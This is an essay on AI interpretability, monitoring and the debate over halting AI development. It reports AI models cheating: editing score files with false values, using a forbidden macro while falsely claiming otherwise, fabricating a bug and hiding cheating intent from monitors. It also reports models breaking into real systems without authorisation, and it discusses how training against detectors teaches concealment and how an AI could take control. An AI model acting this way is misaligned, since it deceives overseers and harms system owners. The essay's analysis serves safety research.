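Compute also limits the tool. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so translating a full 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. When transcripts are longer than about 10,000 tokens, auditors have to choose which parts to read. Probes can cover the whole transcript but detect only what their makers had in mind, so the two tools complement each other fairly well.

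### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces a ranked list of single words, which is too simple to contain an invented story.

Suppose researchers make a tiny change to one of the numbers in a middle layer. The change passes through the later layers and slightly alters the chance of every word the model might write, now or later on. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. It records how much each number in the last layer responds to each number in the middle one. The table for a single prompt would mostly reflect that prompt, so the researchers averaged over a thousand:

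*J* = average of (change in the final layer) / (change in the middle layer)

Researchers read an activation by multiplying it by *J* and applying the model's usual last step, which produces a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point, though the model may never output them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens partway through. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They also swapped "France" for "China" in questions about a capital, a language, a continent and a currency, and all four answers changed to match. Hugging Face's explainer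 *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method doesn't depend on access to Claude.

The researchers call the set of patterns that the lens reads the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience in which a few thoughts at a time become available to the whole brain, but they take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. When they deleted the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. This matters for safety because if a model needs the J-space to work out a plan, auditors have a fairly small place to look for that plan.

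When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked during an audit to improve a system's performance, it edited the file containing the score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. In an audit of the model that exploits its graders' biases, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal.

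A list of words still needs interpreting, because the same word can mean different things. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" meant the model doubted the situation was real. In another case, Claude read search results fabricated to manipulate it, and "fake" meant it had spotted the trick. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to make one up, "fake" referred to its own deception. An alarm triggered by that word would flag a careful model as well as a dishonest one.

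The lens also reads only concepts that fit into a single token, and some of a model's work doesn't pass through the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in perfect Spanish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might be just as automatic. A lens reading that shows nothing alarming is therefore much weaker evidence than one that does.

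### Why reading the chain of thought is no longer enough

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called reading a model's written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. At the time, models usually had to write out their steps to solve a hard problem, so a monitor had a good chance of seeing a complicated plan.

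That opportunity is shrinking, since Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both reveal less in their written reasoning than earlier models did. They may omit a step simply because they can do it without writing it down, as a person can do a sum mentally. But a monitor that reads only text will miss that step whether or not the omission is deliberate.

The Jacobian lens has detected this kind of silent work on a small scale. Researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

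A more worrying case came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line. The model was told not to use a macro, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Natural language autoencoders translated its activations as reasoning about how to mislead the grader, while its written output contained no such reasoning. The false line alone would have shown that the model had cheated, but the activations also gave evidence of intent.

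Not every developer has responded by reading activations. OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment, written after the release of GPT-6.2, describes fixed tests, observation during training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It doesn't mention reading activations. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its models keep getting better at spotting artificial tests, two weaknesses that white-box tools should help with.

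### Investigating the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Logs could show what the models had done, but it was harder to tell whether they knew the systems were real, and the right remedy depends partly on that.

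Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, the company assessed its four cases and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

Lindsey lists these investigations among the interpretability team's recent work. Activations could support a diagnosis of "motivated reasoning", since it concerns how a model treated the evidence and not just what it did next. But investigators also had the models' written reasoning and could rerun the scenarios with changes, so the diagnosis doesn't show how much the activations added. The investigations also found no concealment, and negative findings are harder to establish than positive ones.

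The investigations took place after the damage was done. To prevent an incident, a monitor has to flag a problem while the model is still working, which leaves no time to confirm the finding by other methods.

### Production monitors and the 2027 goal

In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the published tests, in which the tools found things that other methods missed but overlooked too much to replace those methods.

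Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company will miss that goal if the deadline is the start of 2027, which is less than a month away, but it has about 13 months if the deadline is the end of that year.

Reliable detection looks within reach for a few problems that researchers can name, such as test awareness, which several tools now detect and whose measurements change in the expected direction when researchers manipulate it. Detecting hidden motives is much further off. The best published success rate without access to the training data is 12–15% per attempt, on a model whose flaw the researchers had planted themselves. A real audit would combine several tools and many attempts, so its success rate should be higher, but the auditors would then have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

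Progress has been quick. Without the new tool, the same auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, and an equally large jump in 2027 would raise its success rate above 50%. But that would cover only one kind of hidden motive, and "most model problems" includes faults that nobody has yet thought to plant. Anthropic will probably have good detectors for a handful of known problems by the end of 2027, but it will probably miss the goal as Amodei worded it.

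## The argument that the lag justifies halting development

Missing the 2027 goal would not stop Anthropic or its competitors from training more capable models, but advocates of a halt think something should stop them. The best known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from trying to build one.

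### What the lag contributes to the argument

As far as interpretability is concerned, the argument runs:

1. Developers cannot verify what a model is aiming at.
2. Interpretability will not fix this before models can overpower human control.
3. Nobody could undo a failure at that point.
4. Therefore, development should stop short of it.

Few people in the field dispute the first premise, and Amodei accepts it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Interpretability researchers at the leading laboratories flatly rejected this, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

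The lag is the second premise, though with a different deadline from Amodei's. He worried about powerful AI arriving before interpretability matures, whereas this argument concerns the date when AI could defeat human attempts to control it. If that date comes years after powerful AI arrives, interpretability has years longer to mature. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect much extra time. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without breaks. Such an AI is close to Amodei's "country of geniuses", so someone who shares their view can use his dates.

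The argument also depends on the premise that training tends to produce aims that would lead a sufficiently capable model to take control, since being unable to verify a model's aims doesn't show that they are bad. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this premise by comparing training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste without providing energy. Training likewise rewards a model for outward behaviour, such as answers that people approve of, and may leave it with a drive that matches the developer's wishes only while its options are limited.

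The model could kill people without hating them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

The lag can establish little of this argument, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the first premise and 80% sure that interpretability will be late. They think it 50% likely that an unverified model would try to take control and succeed, and 90% likely that nobody could undo the result. If each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of disaster is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 34%. Certainty about the lag would raise this only to 43%. Raising the 50% estimate to 90% instead would bring it to 62%, but that would require evidence about how training affects a model's aims, which the slowness of interpretability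 doesn't provide.

Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture and another advocate of a halt, says that people's understanding of AI is shrinking, which is a stronger claim than that interpretability is behind. If he means the total of what researchers know, his claim is hard to reconcile with the circuits, probes and translations they have produced since 2023. But he could be right about the *share* of a frontier model that anyone understands. If researchers understood 5% of a model with a million concepts and then 2% of one with ten million, they would know four times as much but understand a smaller share. Nobody can measure these shares, so his claim is hard to test. The best evidence for it is probably that the newest models reveal less in their written reasoning than earlier ones did.

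### The submarine and the alchemists

The book discusses interpretability in a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the web page *Resources for Chapter 11*. In the online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* develops the same theme with the story of OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible.

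OceanGate fitted its submersible's hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told critics these would reveal any weakness early enough to act. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After several more dives, the submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

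Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warning signs are of little use to people who can't read them or don't know what to do about them. They think AI companies, like OceanGate, are taking measurements without a theory of which readings are dangerous.

The story supports a more favourable view of interpretability than they take from it. Lochridge refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, so he was asking for something like an MRI. OceanGate could have saved those lives without a mature theory of carbon fibre by stopping the dives after the bang. The gauges worked well enough, but the company had no rule about which reading would end the dives. A frontier developer could set such a rule in advance, although it would have to do so without knowing which readings matter.

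Yudkowsky and Soares compare the whole field of AI safety to alchemy. None of the methods that alchemists in the year 1100 might have proposed for turning lead into gold would have worked, however many they tried, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of AI companies' safety plans. They write that people in an immature field say they are working on measurement because measuring is much easier than working out what would count as a warning. In a mature field, experts would have theories about how a model's thinking changes as it gets smarter, compare those theories with data, and know which parts of the model to monitor.

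Dean Ball of OpenAI instead compares AI to the steam engine in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He points out that people built working steam engines long before they understood the mechanics behind them, and that the effort to understand them produced thermodynamics. He also notes that AI researchers can read every number inside a neural network, an advantage that researchers in most natural sciences lack.

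Interpretability in 2026 has moved beyond alchemy, because its explanations yield predictions that experiments can disprove. For example, when researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" in a model's internal representations, the model stopped answering "Austin", as their explanation predicted. But the field has nothing close to a theory of how a model's aims change as it becomes more intelligent, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares care about most. The steam engine precedent doesn't resolve their worry either, because engineers could learn from early boiler explosions, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no one would survive a failure with superintelligent AI to learn from it.

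### Seeing a bad aim does not remove it

Yudkowsky argued against relying on interpretability in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. Suppose researchers could see that a moderately capable model was planning to kill people, which they can't yet do. They would know not to run it, but they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable model without such a plan. Meanwhile, another company might build a dangerous model without inspecting it. In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind refuses to run the dangerous system, and Facebook destroys the world two years later.

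The best reply is that a developer can throw the model away and train another. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an older account of what the founder of Anthropic's interpretability work hoped to achieve, calls this a "mulligan", a golf term for retaking a bad shot. It adds that developers should ideally audit models throughout development to catch bad aims well before release. The account limits this claim to models that aren't actively deceiving the interpretability tools.

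Even with a tool that no model can deliberately fool, a second try helps only if training produces safe models fairly often. A developer might use the scan from the earlier example, which misses 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and keep training new models until one passes.

| Share of newly trained models that are dangerous | Chance that the model which passes is dangerous |
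|---|---|
| 10% | about 0.6% |
| 90% | about 32% |
| 99.9% | about 98% |

In the last case, the developer would need about 20 attempts to get a clean result, and would then almost certainly release a dangerous model. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the set of drives compatible with human flourishing "vanishingly narrow", which puts them near the bottom of the table. Olah's reply works well for someone near the top. The two sides could agree on the scan's accuracy and still disagree about whether retrying helps.

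Seeing a fault sometimes reveals its cause, so a developer can also do better than retrying at random. When Claude Opus 4.6 kept replying in Russian, researchers used its translated activations to find the mismatched training examples that caused it. Developers can remove examples like those. It is less clear that they could trace a hidden aim to anything so specific, since OpenAI couldn't establish why Astra did poor work on safety research, even with the whole training history available.

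Ball hopes that with much better interpretability, developers could repair models more directly, by simply deactivating the parts responsible for cheating or deceiving and strengthening the good ones. Cammarata's essay, which prompted Ball's, gives a reason to doubt that this would be simple. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata calls "deception" a useful first description, but expects the building blocks of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for alignment. If deception depends on parts that the model also uses to write fiction or predict what people believe, switching them off would damage those abilities too.

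Yudkowsky's objection is right about the hardest cases but too broad, because detection already helps developers repair ordinary faults. Detecting a dangerous aim in a very capable model mainly gives developers a reason to stop, and stopping protects people only if other developers stop as well.

### Training against a detector

A developer with a good detector might naturally try to fix the model by penalising it whenever the detector responds. Another item in *AGI Ruin* warns, as Amodei later did, that the model may learn to hide the problem instead. Yudkowsky writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." People now often call training against a detector in this way the "Most Forbidden Technique".

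In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote down its intention. The experiment penalised only written reasoning. Penalising signs of cheating in a model's activations would also push it to hide them, though activations may be harder to disguise because the model has to keep computing with them.

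Training on a detector may ruin it. Developers can avoid this by keeping their detectors out of training, as Amodei recommends. They then face the earlier difficulty that an alarm gives them a reason to start again but no direct way to fix the model. Yudkowsky's two objections are therefore stronger together than either is alone.

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, is looking for a way to avoid this problem. For each training example, the training process calculates a small change to every weight in the model, and the full list of these changes is called the gradient. According to *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, the company's method seems to split the gradient into parts with recognisable meanings and apply only some of them. If people reward an answer that is both accurate and flattering, a developer could apply the part of the gradient that makes the model more accurate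 and leave out the part that makes it more flattering. This never penalises the model for a flattering thought, so training doesn't reward hiding one.

This difference is real, but it may not be enough. If some of the tendency to flatter is in a part labelled "politeness", the developer will let it through, and over millions of examples training could favour whatever the labels miss. The post's answer to whether the new structure makes the difference is "I don't know!" Goodfire calls the approach a long-term goal, and its early example is a project to reduce hallucinations. A hallucinating model isn't trying to keep its hallucinations, so success there would be little evidence that the approach works on a model with an aim to protect.

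The human brain may offer a more encouraging precedent. People feel compassion when they hear that a distant friend is suffering, which suggests that the brain's reward system responds to the belief itself and not just to what they see. In effect, the brain trains on a readout of the person's thoughts, yet compassion generally lasts a lifetime. But people also avoid news that would upset them, which is a way of evading the detector. The precedent shows that training on internal states need not fail completely, but it doesn't give developers a method for making it work.

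### From today's models to smarter ones

Even if researchers fully understood a current model and could repair its faults, Yudkowsky and Soares would still ask what happens when its successor is smarter. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask how the forces behind an AI's behaviour would shift as it gained new and more extreme options, and how it would change itself once it could. *AGI Ruin* makes the related point that people overseeing a system smarter than they are can't check every possibility it considers.

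*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that researchers have mainly used interpretability to explain models after the fact, and rarely to predict anything about future systems.

The sucralose example is rather favourable to interpretability. An observer who only watched prehistoric people eat could not have told whether they wanted energy or sweetness, because ripe fruit provided both. An observer who could read their brains might have found a drive for sweetness and no representation of calories. That observer couldn't have predicted sucralose, but could have warned that these people's behaviour would stop serving evolution's "goal" as soon as something sweet contained no energy. Reading drives directly can reveal this kind of mismatch before anyone is able to act on it.

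Developers can also study each new generation of models anew, so they don't need everything they learn to carry over. Cammarata reports that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right, the lag might shrink as models grow, at least for individual neurons.

These replies work as long as models improve in small steps. A developer who scans each generation can check last year's conclusions against this year's model and find a failure while the model is still controllable. The replies don't help with the first model that could defeat its developers, because the properties that matter in that model might not exist in its predecessors. A larger jump between generations makes evidence from earlier models less useful, so the scan of the new model has to succeed without it.

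### Is there only one chance?

Engineers usually learn from failure. Early military submarines often flooded or exploded, and modern ones rarely do. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people might learn to read the warning signs in AI if they could destroy the world and reset it a few dozen times. They add that even if humanity could return to the week before the disaster, experts still wouldn't know what the AI had been thinking. They contrast this with OceanGate, where investigators could work out from the wreckage what had happened to the hull.

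Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, answered *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. He also thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about how much of a model researchers might understand and what they could do with that understanding. He agrees that the problem is hard, and says he would be more sympathetic if Yudkowsky made these claims with moderate confidence.

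The events of 2026 give some support to each view. Investigators learned something about the models' faults from the Claude break-ins, the kind of early failure that Christiano thinks people can learn from. But in a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem with earlier warning signs that also applies here. It is hard to tell whether an AI that misbehaves in a test is reasoning strategically or acting out how it thinks an AI is supposed to behave. Engineers may dismiss each incident as not quite real, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the engineers "might even be right most of the time".

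Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Astral Codex Ten, contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who look for moderate measures that keep them on good terms with industry, universities and government. He counts himself among the uncertain people in AI safety, who expect AI to be an exciting technology but see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30% chance that it turns against humanity. People with these views can accept everything the book says about how little developers understand their models, but they don't think ignorance about a model's aims makes a lethal outcome nearly certain.

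The argument's age is one reason to doubt that certainty. Yudkowsky was already warning about superintelligence in 2008, when he imagined systems very different from language models. If the danger doesn't depend on how anyone builds the AI, as his defenders can say, then the details of modern training, which the book discusses at length, can't add much support to its conclusion. If the details do matter, then it also matters that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which evolution had no equivalent of. That might give them aims closer to human ones than the sucralose comparison suggests.

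Justifying a halt doesn't require near-certainty of catastrophe, however. A 15% chance of killing eight billion people is far more risk than any regulator would accept from a power station or a drug. Given the same lag, someone who accepts Alexander's estimate of the risk would have to weigh how far a halt would reduce it, what the downsides would be and whether governments could enforce it, while someone who accepts Yudkowsky's would think almost any halt with a chance of working is worth trying.

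The lower numbers also don't settle when to stop. In 2023, Yudkowsky said that neither he nor the signatories of an open letter calling for a pause claimed that existing models were dangerous. He wanted to act anyway because people could already see that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to ensure a good outcome. The same reasoning favours leaving a margin now, because a developer that can't verify a model's aims or be sure what it can do won't know exactly where the threshold is.

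### What would end a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it.

The Statement's proposed ban is narrower than a halt on all more capable frontier models, since a company could keep improving its models as long as it wasn't developing superintelligence. The Statement also doesn't mention interpretability. Perfect interpretability wouldn't automatically end the ban, and scientists could in principle reach a consensus without it, for example by proving that a different kind of AI was safe. In practice, they would find it hard to agree that a neural network was safe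 if nobody could check its aims.

Consensus is a demanding and vague condition. The Statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist or how many dissenters would block consensus. The disagreement between OpenAI employees and interpretability researchers over Cammarata's essay shows how difficult consensus could be to reach.

MIRI's more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and track AI chips to verify compliance. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times that limit, so the agreement would stop companies from training even new models of that size by similar methods. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

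The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Most work on interpreting existing models should be able to continue, because it does neither. The difficult cases are findings that improve both understanding and capabilities, such as the discovery of induction heads. Goodfire's method for choosing what a model learns from each example would be another difficult case. It might make models safer, but it might also make training more efficient, and a limit on arithmetic operations is less effective when each operation achieves more.

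A halt of this kind would give interpretability researchers more time but no new frontier models to study. They might come to understand the models of 2026 extremely well and still not know whether their conclusions applied to anything smarter. Somebody would have to build a smarter model to test that. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares insist on theory, since only a theory could justify confidence about a system that doesn't exist yet. They don't consider this hopeless, and their short answer in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that intelligence is "probably" understandable in principle.

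MIRI would keep the agreement in force until AI development can proceed without risking the catastrophes the agreement is meant to prevent. This describes the goal but doesn't give a test that a laboratory could pass.

### Which finding would change their minds?

Cammarata's October 2026 essay was nearly such a test, because it challenged the belief that models are inscrutable. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that the news was good enough that "even Eliezer will have to lower his pdoom", his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Roon added that alignment could start to become a "normal science", which is almost exactly what the alchemy chapter denies.

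According to IBTimes UK, the sharpest scepticism of the essay came from Yudkowsky, who responded with a "pointed parable" and didn't accept its conclusions. thezvi interprets him as having lowered his estimate slightly, "but not all that much". The two accounts are compatible, because someone can welcome a result and still think people are drawing the wrong lesson from it.

A small change also fits the structure of his argument. Readable neurons are relevant to only part of the second premise, because someone could know what every neuron does without knowing what the model is planning. In the example with made-up numbers, if the chance that interpretability arrives too late fell from 80% to 60%, the chance of disaster would fall from 34% to about 26%. The essay gives no reason to change the other figures.

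Still, halt advocates risk making their position impossible to refute. If a scan finds a plan to deceive, they can cite it as proof of danger, and if it finds nothing, they can say the tool is too weak or the model too clever. Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, describes this mistake. If an alarm would make someone more worried, the absence of an alarm must make them at least slightly less worried. The reduction can be tiny when a scan misses most dangerous models, but it should grow as the scan improves. A halt advocate who accepts this should be able to say how good a scan would have to be before a clean result mattered.

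Yudkowsky and Soares's description of a mature field suggests an experiment, though they don't name a particular one. Before a developer trains its next model, interpretability researchers would study the current one and publish predictions about how the next one's aims will differ, including how it will behave when it has options the current one lacks. Other researchers would then check these predictions against the new model. If the predictions held over several generations, even where behavioural tests had suggested otherwise, it would be hard to keep calling the field alchemy.

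Three teams could run a convincing test of whether a model's bad aim can be removed. The first would give a model a hidden aim and train it to resist discovery. The second would have to find the aim and remove it without training against a detector. The third would check the result with tools that the second had never used. Success on many such models would answer the objection that seeing a bad aim doesn't remove it, at least for models no smarter than those tested.

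Either result should move someone who supports a halt mainly because of the lag. It would be less persuasive to someone who thinks the first model able to overpower its developers will differ from all its predecessors in ways no earlier test could reveal. Nobody can refute that belief by experiment beforehand, so anyone who holds it would need a theory good enough to trust without a test.

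## The argument that the lag justifies faster interpretability research

Amodei agrees with halt advocates that developers can't verify their models' goals and that interpretability lags behind AI capabilities. But in 2025 he wanted faster interpretability research, because he didn't believe anyone could stop AI development.

### "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it"

Amodei writes that perhaps the most important lesson of his decade in the field is that AI progress is "inexorable". He thinks people can still change the order in which developers build things, the uses they choose and how they release the results. Getting interpretability to mature before powerful AI arrives would be one way to influence how AI develops.

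If capabilities will grow whatever anyone does, the main thing people can still influence is how well they understand the more capable models when those arrive. Every advance in interpretability helps a little, so the research is worth doing even if a tool for examining a whole model comes late. One laboratory can also build a useful tool on its own, whereas a halt achieves little unless nearly every developer joins.

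This is a good argument for the research even if AI progress isn't inevitable, since someone who thinks a halt is possible could want better tools just as much. Amodei relies on inevitability only to rule out a halt, and he gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI is so valuable that slowing it down, even among companies in democratic countries, would be like trying to stop "a freight train with your toe". The second is that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, neither could risk waiting.

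### Smoking-gun evidence

Amodei allows one exception in a footnote, where he says a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. He saw no such evidence in 2025 but expected interpretability to be the most likely source of it. Faster research might therefore bring about a slowdown, which he thought nobody could achieve by arguing for it.

Evidence from inside a model can establish intent. For example, translated activations showed Claude Mythos Preview reasoning about how to mislead its grader. But the evidence will often be less clear. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, says that many warning signs won't come with conclusive evidence, partly because researchers lose information when they translate a model's complicated internals into a concept like "goal".

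The evidence that alarmed people in 2026 came mostly from AI systems' behaviour, which showed that something had gone wrong without anyone needing to read activations. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers then admitted to similar incidents. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

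Interpretability seems to have benefited more from the incidents than it helped to reveal the danger. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff scrambled over the summer to understand the breaches, and that its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. Interpretability may yet produce the decisive evidence about models' goals, but Amodei's forecast of where the evidence would come from hasn't come true so far.

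### Access to frontier models

Another argument against a halt is that interpretability researchers need frontier models to study, because some faults appear only in capable models. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 leaves more of its reasoning unwritten than earlier models did, so researchers couldn't have examined this change with only the earlier models. A halt would prevent further findings of this kind.

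However, outsiders often can't study the frontier models that already exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists the deep access that companies had given safety researchers as of July 2025. Google DeepMind had published the weights of Gemma 3, which isn't a frontier model, and OpenAI offered a public service for fine-tuning models with reinforcement learning. Anthropic had given employee-level access to one named researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models. Outsiders needed more access at the first three companies, which those companies could grant without training new models.

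Researchers can also learn a great deal from weaker models if they get the whole training record. Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its models along with the data and code behind them, reports that Goodfire used this material to predict, before the full training run, how a model's behaviour would change, and to trace a decline in safety to individual training examples. Goodfire couldn't have done this with the weights alone. Such a study would still miss a fault that appears only in frontier models, so the access argument has some force, but it supports opening up existing models at least as much as building new ones.

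### Amodei's three proposals

The first proposal is to add more people and money. Amodei encourages Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and invites academics to join because much of the work needs little computing power. He thinks neuroscientists would be especially suited to it, since they could collect data from artificial networks far more easily than from brains. He also warns competitors that Anthropic will use interpretability to win customers who need explanations for decisions, and that companies that don't like this should invest in it too.

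His second proposal is a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He prefers this to mandatory scans, which he considers premature. Companies could learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving responsibly. But a company could comply by disclosing that it doesn't use interpretability at all, and disclosure changes behaviour only if customers, employees or governments react to it.

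The third is to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Amodei believes that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could "spend" on interpretability before going on to truly powerful AI.

### What the lead would buy

Amodei's dates imply that a full MRI for AI models will arrive 3 to 9 years after powerful AI. If democracies used all of a two-year lead from export controls to let interpretability catch up, the smallest gap would fall from 3 years to 1. With a one-year lead, the largest would fall from 9 years to 8. Export controls alone would therefore leave a gap of 1 to 8 years, so the plan also needs faster research or slower AI.

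How much faster would the research have to go? Suppose the MRI needs *N* years of work at the 2025 pace, powerful AI is *Y* years away, and spending the lead adds *d* years. Interpretability finishes on time if it speeds up by a factor of

*N* / (*Y* + *d*).

| Case, counting from 2025 | Speed-up needed without the lead | Speed-up needed if the lead is spent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years of work, powerful AI in 2027, two-year lead | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
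| 10 years of work, powerful AI in 2026, one-year lead | 10 times | 5 times |

The lead halves the required speed-up in both cases. In the first case, the research would need to go only a quarter faster, which Amodei's other proposals might plausibly achieve. In the second, it would still have to go five times faster.

These figures are generous to the plan, because Amodei wants to use only part of the lead and still stay ahead of China. Also, if several American companies are a few months apart, none of them can use a two-year national lead unless the others slow down too. Amodei says in a footnote that such a slowdown among companies in democratic countries is nearly impossible. So competition among American companies might still prevent a slowdown even if export controls removed the pressure from China.

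A single company could try to build a lead. Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026 with safeguards that stop outsiders from using the model for frontier AI development. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic gave national security as its reason, but that some people suspected it wanted a big lead so that it would be more likely to pause eventually. A company that only wanted power or profit would do the same, so outsiders can't tell from the safeguards whether Anthropic would ever use its lead for safety.

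### What governments and companies did

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that technologists often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan proposed a research programme and "AI Hackathons" open to outside experts, according to Breaking Defense. It also recommended that the government prioritise interpretability in its next national strategy for AI research, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan*.

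The Federation of American Scientists proposed much the same priority in a memo, along with federal funding through grants, prizes and tax credits. It focuses more on adoption than on catastrophe, arguing that if capabilities outrun interpretability, policymakers will have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind. The Federation also recommends research agreements between agencies and interpretability organisations, and a preference for interpretable AI in government purchasing. It restated both recommendations in its response to the Action Plan. The purchasing rule would need a ranking of how interpretable different systems are, which the Federation admits is hard to define.

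The research programme took shape slowly. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams from the Pentagon's research agency, appeared in June, eleven months after the Action Plan. DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI standards centre, and offers universities access to frontier-scale models and computing power. One of its challenges is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress. Another is to explain why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions, since existing methods mostly explain single tokens. These are sensible priorities, but DARPA was still inviting proposals nearly halfway through 2026, the first of the two years in which Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive.

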